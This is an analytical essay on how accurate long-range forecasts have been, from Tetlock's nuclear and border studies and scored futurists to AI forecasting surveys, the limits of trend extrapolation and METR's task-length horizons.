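Philip Tetlock has said that in his early research the accuracy of expert political predictions "declined toward chance five years out", but the scores in his 2005 book, which Muehlhauser reproduced for Open Philanthropy, show a fairly small decline from a low starting point. Experts' forecasts for the next year or two accounted for only about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer-range forecasts, mostly for three to five years ahead, accounted for about 13%. In Tetlock's later tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year ahead.

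Real long-range evidence became available only in 2022, when some of the other forecasts Tetlock had collected came due. Tetlock and colleagues had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible border changes, including secessions. Some participants specialised in these subjects, and the others were well-educated generalists.

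The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Result over all three periods | Nuclear status: specialists | Nuclear status: generalists | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists |
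|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The nuclear specialists forecast clearly better than the generalists, giving higher probabilities to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and raising fewer false alarms. Over 25 years their Brier score was about 0.05. Someone who ruled out any change would have scored worse, about 0.12, because the answer to 5 of the 42 questions was yes. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006.

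Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and as forecasts became longer, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no equally reliable account of why borders move. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, and helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead.

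Participants also had trouble turning a short-range risk into a long-range one. If the chance of an event in one period is *f*, and it stays the same from one period to the next, the chance of at least one such event in *T* independent periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the risk is the same in each five-year period, a 10% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised it by too little for the longer period. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

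These were favourable conditions for forecasting. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. Predicting no change will usually be right for such things, and past cases provide a reasonable starting estimate for the exceptions. About 65% of all answers were zero. The samples were also tiny, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988, and the researchers describe the exercise as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Still, the nuclear specialists showed some skill at forecasting this far ahead, which sceptics had claimed nobody could do.

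Long-range forecasts of economic growth can also be reliable if they give a range. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested statistical models on long historical records from many countries, using only data from before each forecast. The models produced ranges, for up to 50 years ahead, that were meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time. For growth in income per person, inflation and productivity growth, several models came close to that rate in the typical country. The economic forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded only 18% of the time, but most of them had to predict a particular figure at roughly the right time. A model can reach 68% coverage by giving wide ranges, so good coverage does not show that it could predict whether growth would be fast or slow.

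### The dispute over futurists

Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen put a common reply to him, asking how well past thinkers predicted the future, including those not famous for having been right. Karnofsky answered in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* with a study he had commissioned of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science fiction writers of their time.

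Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead, and many looked more than 50. About half of Asimov's were right, and Karnofsky was impressed by how unobvious they seemed. Clarke was right about as often, but his predictions were less surprising. About 35% of Heinlein's were right, and Karnofsky thought little of those. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, Karnofsky adds that the comparison is in many ways unfair to present forecasts about AI, because the three writers put much less work into their predictions.

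The programmer and blogger Dan Luu examined a different group of futurists and judged them much more harshly. He gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%. He found too few predictions by the designer Buckminster Fuller to rate, and he found the trend-watcher John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, though Naisbitt did better than most on the general picture. Luu blames the way many futurists reasoned. Kaku, for example, treated quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as solutions to almost everything and expected exponential progress in all of them. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the same forum, Luu regards this record as evidence against current attempts to predict the long-run future.

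Part of the disagreement is about whom to include. Neither the three science fiction writers nor the people on Luu's list are a random sample of futurists. But two careful people can also score the same predictions differently. For example, Kott and Perconti's 81 military forecasts had an average accuracy of 76%. The figure rises to 81% if a forecast counts as right when it is at least half true, and falls to 73% if it has to be more than half true. Kott and Perconti also give a figure of 89% for forecasts that pointed to a promising line of research, whether or not anyone had built the system.

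Scorers must also decide how much credit an easy prediction deserves. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people would use telephone screens for "studying documents and photographs" as well as for seeing each other. That was correct, but visitors to the New York World's Fair could already try a telephone with a screen that year. Scorers may disagree about whether he foresaw the smartphone or modestly extended a machine on display, and they cannot settle the question without a record of what other informed people expected in 1964.

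What counts as a good score depends on who is judging. If half of the predictions made 50 years ahead come true, that should impress anyone who thinks such predictions are hopeless. Someone deciding where to spend money will be less impressed, because nobody could tell beforehand which predictions would come true.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on its author's reading of many old predictions, offers a way to reconcile some of these views. According to the essay, futurists were fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social consequences. The bulk studies seem to contradict the claim about timing, since Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. But Mullins could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, which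 left out 187 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis. Those would include some of the most over-optimistic predictions.

### Forecasting something without precedent

Long-range forecasts of what AI will be able to do have some support from the record, because forecasters have done comparatively well on information technology when they had a steady trend to follow. The record of forecasts about AI itself is separate and shorter. Forecasts of how AI will change society have much less support, because most of the technology studies scored whether or when a device appeared, and hardly anyone has scored large numbers of predictions about social effects.

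The record also gives good reason to distrust very high confidence. Suppose that Kahn and Wiener, who knew a great deal about technology, had given each of their hundred innovations a 90% chance. With 45 of them right, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. This applies equally to people who are sure that AI will transform civilisation by 2050 and people who are sure that it will not, since both are making long-range forecasts.

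A good record on ordinary questions may be little evidence that a forecaster can judge the chance of a rare event, so it may not tell us whom to believe about AI. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11%, and generalists 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. Had one occurred before 2007, they would have scored worse, with a combined Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the generalists. The true risk may have been lower than either group thought, or the world may have been lucky, and we cannot tell which from one run of history. For the hundred years to 2097, the specialists said 40% and the generalists 42%, so knowing which group had the better record does not help to narrow the estimate.

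## How well have forecasts about AI done?

For most of the field's history, the best-known forecasters of AI expected too much too soon. Since about 2022, people forecasting what AI systems can do have mostly underestimated them.

### The early predictions

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to.

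Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 AI predictions from the 1950s onwards for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, whichever decade the prediction was made in, so Simon's forecast of twenty years was typical. Forecasters may have preferred dates that were soon enough to interest people but far enough away that they wouldn't be embarrassed if they were wrong.

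Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how people reached their predictions as a list of who was an expert, so their study is not evidence that expertise is useless in forecasting AI.

Few of the early predictions came with probabilities, so we can check calibration only in a handful of recent exercises.

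### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

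| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the specialists also expected faster progress in green technology, which advanced less than either group had forecast. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

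Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The institute notes that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities.

The most important finding for long-range forecasts is that people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risks to humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%, according to figures cited by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Accuracy on the questions that have already resolved therefore does not clearly show whether to trust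 the more worried or the less worried forecasters about 2100.

Part of the explanation may be that the two sides did not disagree enough about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. An outcome helps us choose between two forecasters only if they gave it different probabilities. The Olympiad result favours someone who gave it 8.6% over someone who gave it 2.3% by the ratio of those probabilities, almost four to one. If both had given it 5%, the result would give us no reason to trust one over the other about 2100.

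Neither side changed the other's views much, even though the participants had four months to discuss the risks and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues think this makes sense if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when no upcoming result could embarrass them.

A correlation near zero on 38 questions, most of them not about AI, does not prove that short-range skill is irrelevant. More questions resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree more on some of these. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while specialists gave 9%.

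### A year-ahead survey of enthusiasts

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 forecasters heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results with the organisers.

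| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
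| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest error on a benchmark was for Cybench. Some forecasters had not extended its existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills.

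Forecasters did worse on revenue and public concern than on benchmarks. They expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached. The partly outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but many forecasters also reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. Forecasters also expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on these topics than on benchmarks.

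The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many doubted that a model could devise a new threat. But the higher rating also covered models that could give useful help to someone with only basic training, and the forecasters had underestimated that possibility.

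In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so a good forecast of the benchmarks was compatible with either view. This undercuts an inference in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next survey. It noted that the forecasters had been about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, and said that this would "naively" put the world on course for human-level AI in that year.

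The 2026 survey closed in January and cannot be fully scored until the year ends. Early signs suggest forecasters were again too cautious about software. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her 2026 forecasts on 14 January. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reported that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the project's staff had expected, though the staff are known for predicting rapid progress.

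### The researchers' median date

The largest survey of AI researchers covers a much longer period. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 when Grace and colleagues asked the same question in the summer of 2022.

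A 13-year shift in little more than a year suggests that researchers had no firm basis for either date. There was significant news between the surveys, including the launch of ChatGPT, but the expected dates for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay, moved earlier by only one year on average.

Forecasts of distant dates are very sensitive to the assumed speed of progress. In 2023, the year 2060 was 37 years away and 2047 was 24. If the amount of progress still needed was the same, a researcher who came to think that AI was advancing about one and a half times as fast would have moved their forecast from 2060 to 2047. That may be a reasonable response to a year like 2023, but a slow year could then move the forecast later by just as much.

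The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. Grace and colleagues asked other participants about occupations instead of tasks, and their answers gave a date of 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two definitions are nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The instructions for both questions told people to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so a difference between capability and deployment should not account for the gap, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring both.

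Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the difference between the two groups' answers. The group asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think harder about the difficult cases. If so, it is not obvious which group's answer to prefer, because the examples may have prompted more careful thought or may have biased them.

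Another change in wording doubled the expected wait. Participants who were given several probabilities and asked to name a year for each put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away. Those who were given several years and asked for the probability by each one put it 34 years away. The 2047 forecast combines these two results.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to do better by asking the same panel, known as LEAP, more precise questions over several years. The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters.

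The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, where AI would stand on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale in 2040. Electricity is a level 8 on that scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had hardly changed their views after four months of argument, so perhaps seeing nine months of new AI systems was more persuasive. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

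Another of the panel's early results needed a correction. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for reality. It then reported these shares as probabilities, saying the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

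Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert sees a 51% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of so little progress that nobody will. The expert could sensibly answer the question with 51%, the average expected share, or 100%, the most likely share, but only 51% matches the expert's probability of rapid progress. The institute accepted the point, and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

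The critics also objected that there was no option below "slow", even though the slow scenario already included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours. One critic called that scenario "extremely aggressive". One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. At least in mathematics, later progress supports the institute's side of the dispute over how demanding the scenario was. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by late 2026 it had already solved hundreds of open ones. The objection to the list of options still has some merit, because people tend to treat the range they are offered as a guide to what is reasonable.

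### A forecast that was wrong about AI and may still score well

The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how much a score can depend on the exact wording of the question. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, in September 2026. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

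Other forecasters had been even more doubtful. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was still December 2035 in June 2026. That question was stricter, because the AI had to work independently and the proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

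The panel's question has not resolved, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that "solved" means recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. The solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Only the institute can award a prize, under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute does not consider a computer check enough for the prize, and mathematicians must also understand the proof. For AI's assistance to count as substantial, a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the solution was unlikely without it.

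Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be no. The median expert forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, which is very good. Someone who had foreseen both solutions but answered 95% without checking the rules would score 0.90, close to the worst possible. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, checked the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

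The panellists' written reasons are more informative than their scores will be. Many who gave low probabilities argued that these problems need deep new ideas, which the current kind of AI could not produce. Others pointed to the two-year rule. The first group were wrong about AI, but they will receive credit for their low probabilities along with the second group, who were right about the prize. Many who gave high probabilities relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. He was close on the date, though OpenAI released the solution.

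### Errors about capability and errors about effects

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own as a panel member, with 18 months of progress. He found that forecasters most consistently underestimated capability. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected, but it had reached 94% by September. He had also expected AI to score 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before then.

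AI's ability to forecast has also improved sooner than the panel expected. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment) reports that the median superforecaster gave 2028 as the year by which AI would beat a benchmark set by superforecasters, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). This progress doesn't yet help much with forecasting the long run. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says researchers still need to find out how much AI's skill declines when it moves from traditional forecasting questions to other kinds.

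Forecasts of deployment were also too low, but by less. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society as a whole don't show this pattern. Most forecasters expected no large change in national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern. These are only a few observations over a short period, and "no large change" is an easy forecast to get right for a year or two. Still, they don't suggest that people who underestimated AI's abilities also underestimated its effects by a similar amount.

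Company leaders were the main group to expect too much of AI's abilities. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Some missed by more, such as Elon Musk, who said in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines can exaggerate how often people underestimate AI. Benchmark records can only go up, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in October, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year has finished. The same is true of a forecast that something will happen by 2040. The finished exercises avoid this problem. They also found that people had mostly expected too little of AI, although the AI Digest survey found a smaller and less consistent error.

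### What a run of underestimates implies

Several underestimates in a row may come from one mistake. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of all four happening of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models raised the scores on several tests at once. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of getting all four would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. That is still a bad miss, but it is more like one large surprise than four separate failures of judgement. Todd gives a similar account of his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

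Forecasters also learn from such mistakes. If they knew their forecasts for next year were too low, they would raise them until the forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his assumptions at the end of 2025. Cotra's experience in early 2026 suggests that not everyone had corrected enough. Anyone forecasting AI's abilities a year ahead therefore has good reason to start from the recent trend, and to doubt a forecast that falls well below it without a specific explanation.

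The record gives less support for adding a permanent allowance for surprise. An observer in 1985 could have concluded from Simon's predictions that people always expect too much of AI. Discounting enthusiasts' forecasts would have worked well for many years, then led to large errors in the 2020s. Researchers have also revised their expectations in both directions. Fifteen of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues had later expected dates in 2023, despite the excitement that year. Forecasters of nuclear power also made large errors after two decades of rapid growth.

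It would also be a mistake to infer from underestimated abilities that the effects will be larger. If someone had told the panel in 2025 that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within eighteen months, many members would surely have expected more economic change by then too. AI did prove it, but that change has not appeared. Either the effects take longer to arrive than the abilities, or abilities of this kind affect the economy less than people assume. We can't tell which from the forecasts scored so far.

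## Can today's trends be extended for decades?

Extending the recent trend is a good way to forecast AI's abilities a year ahead, and forecasters often fail to beat it. Over decades the method is much riskier, because growth may stop following the same curve and small errors in the measured growth rate compound.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, for instance by doubling each year. Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve instead. The best-known S-curve, the logistic curve, is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

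A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is only 5% lower at 5% of the ceiling, but 50% lower at half the ceiling. This follows from the fact that when the exponential has reached a fraction x of the ceiling, the logistic curve has reached x/(1 + x).

Suppose that a measure of AI's ability starts out doubling every year and has now reached 5% of a ceiling that nobody knows about. Few measures of AI are accurate to within 5%, so the data would still fit an exponential. In a little over four years the measure would reach half its ceiling, and the exponential forecast would be twice the true figure. After eight and a half years the forecast would be twenty times the true figure.

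Forecasters could not work out the ceiling from the speed of growth either. When a trend has reached 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 5%, so a doubling time that began at four months would have lengthened by about six days.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the testing organisation METR, rejects a logistic curve for METR's results because growth has not slowed. It adds that when data are available for only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

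### Kurzweil and Modis

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces a years-long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis over which curve describes human progress. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so overall progress stays exponential. He extends this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the start of the universe and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. Modis replies that everything subject to competition has natural limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential.

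Modis's own forecast of internet use shows how hard it is to predict a ceiling even when there must be one. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to several years of data, which was sensible because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. He expected use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. He did describe the forecast as notional and said that new data could change it.

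Kurzweil's argument depends on a successor arriving in time whenever a technology levels off. This happened in computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. That history does not guarantee that successors will always arrive or keep up the same pace. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to propose a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

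Kurzweil says he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. If so, the data they both use cannot settle the disagreement, because an exponential and an S-curve with a distant ceiling fit it equally well.

### How forecast errors grow

Even without a ceiling, a trend that has lasted a few years is weak evidence about the next few decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be and tested the answer on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, American milk and Japanese beer.

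One model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, unlike temporary departures from a fixed trend line. If a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

A forecaster estimates the average change from *m* past yearly changes and extends it *h* years ahead. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, which is roughly the size of a typical one. The shocks still to come add K² × *h* to the variance of the forecast. The estimate of the average change is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year for *h* years, which adds K² × *h*²/*m*. The total is

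forecast error variance = K² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

For a forecast 25 years ahead based on 5 yearly changes, the bracket is 25 + 125 = 150. The typical error is the square root of this, about 12, times K. With 30 yearly changes, the bracket is about 46 and the typical error is about 7 times K. Most of the error with the short series comes from not knowing the true speed of the trend. The forecaster normally also has to estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This raises the typical error for the short series to about 17 times K but leaves the error for the long series almost unchanged.

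For example, the cost of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell by an average of 36% a year over 37 years of data, with a K of 0.38 on the logarithmic scale. A forecast 25 years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 13 if it used 30 yearly changes, and by a factor of about 100 if it used 5. But over 25 years the trend would reduce the cost by a factor of about 77,000, so even the worse forecast would probably be right that memory would become much cheaper.

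To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts from many past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five yearly changes before its starting date. The errors grew roughly as expected once the researchers allowed for shocks that tend to continue from one year to the next. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, which suggests that a fast-improving technology like AI will be harder to forecast.

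The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. The formula therefore gives the error for a technology that keeps improving, but leaves out much of the risk that improvement stops.

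### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's series is probably the most widely quoted trend in AI's abilities. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the agent should succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This horizon measures how long the work takes a person, and the agents are usually several times faster.

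The original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal, so that a computer can check the result. The people METR times are also new to the project, like recent hires. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a day, since the professional already knows the project and has to deal with colleagues and unclear goals.

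Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that agents such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave longer doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

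The series begins with models from 2019, so it has about seven yearly changes. With that many, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about 11 times K for a forecast 25 years ahead. The formula also assumes that the underlying speed stays constant, and the falling doubling times are a reason to doubt that.

Even a ten-year extrapolation gives strange results. If AI starts with tasks that take a person one working week, and that length doubles every 210 days, after ten years it would be able to do tasks that take a person about 3,400 years. Doubling every 3.6 months would give more than 200 million years. Nobody could time a person on such a task. METR does not treat work as one long task if people could easily divide it into independent parts, so solving a thousand one-hour problems still counts as a one-hour task. The trend may well continue for some time, but the time a person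 needs for a task will stop being a meaningful measure of AI ability long before 2050.

METR has already had trouble measuring the best models. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In February it estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. A benchmark gives the least information about the newest models, which forecasters most want to know about.

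The estimated rate of growth seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a forum writer, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis did not test what would happen if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could then be wrong too.

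The same proportional increase in task length can add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

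METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress on the judgement tasks is less impressive. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models on mathematics and programming by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is harder when nobody will know for months whether an answer was good.

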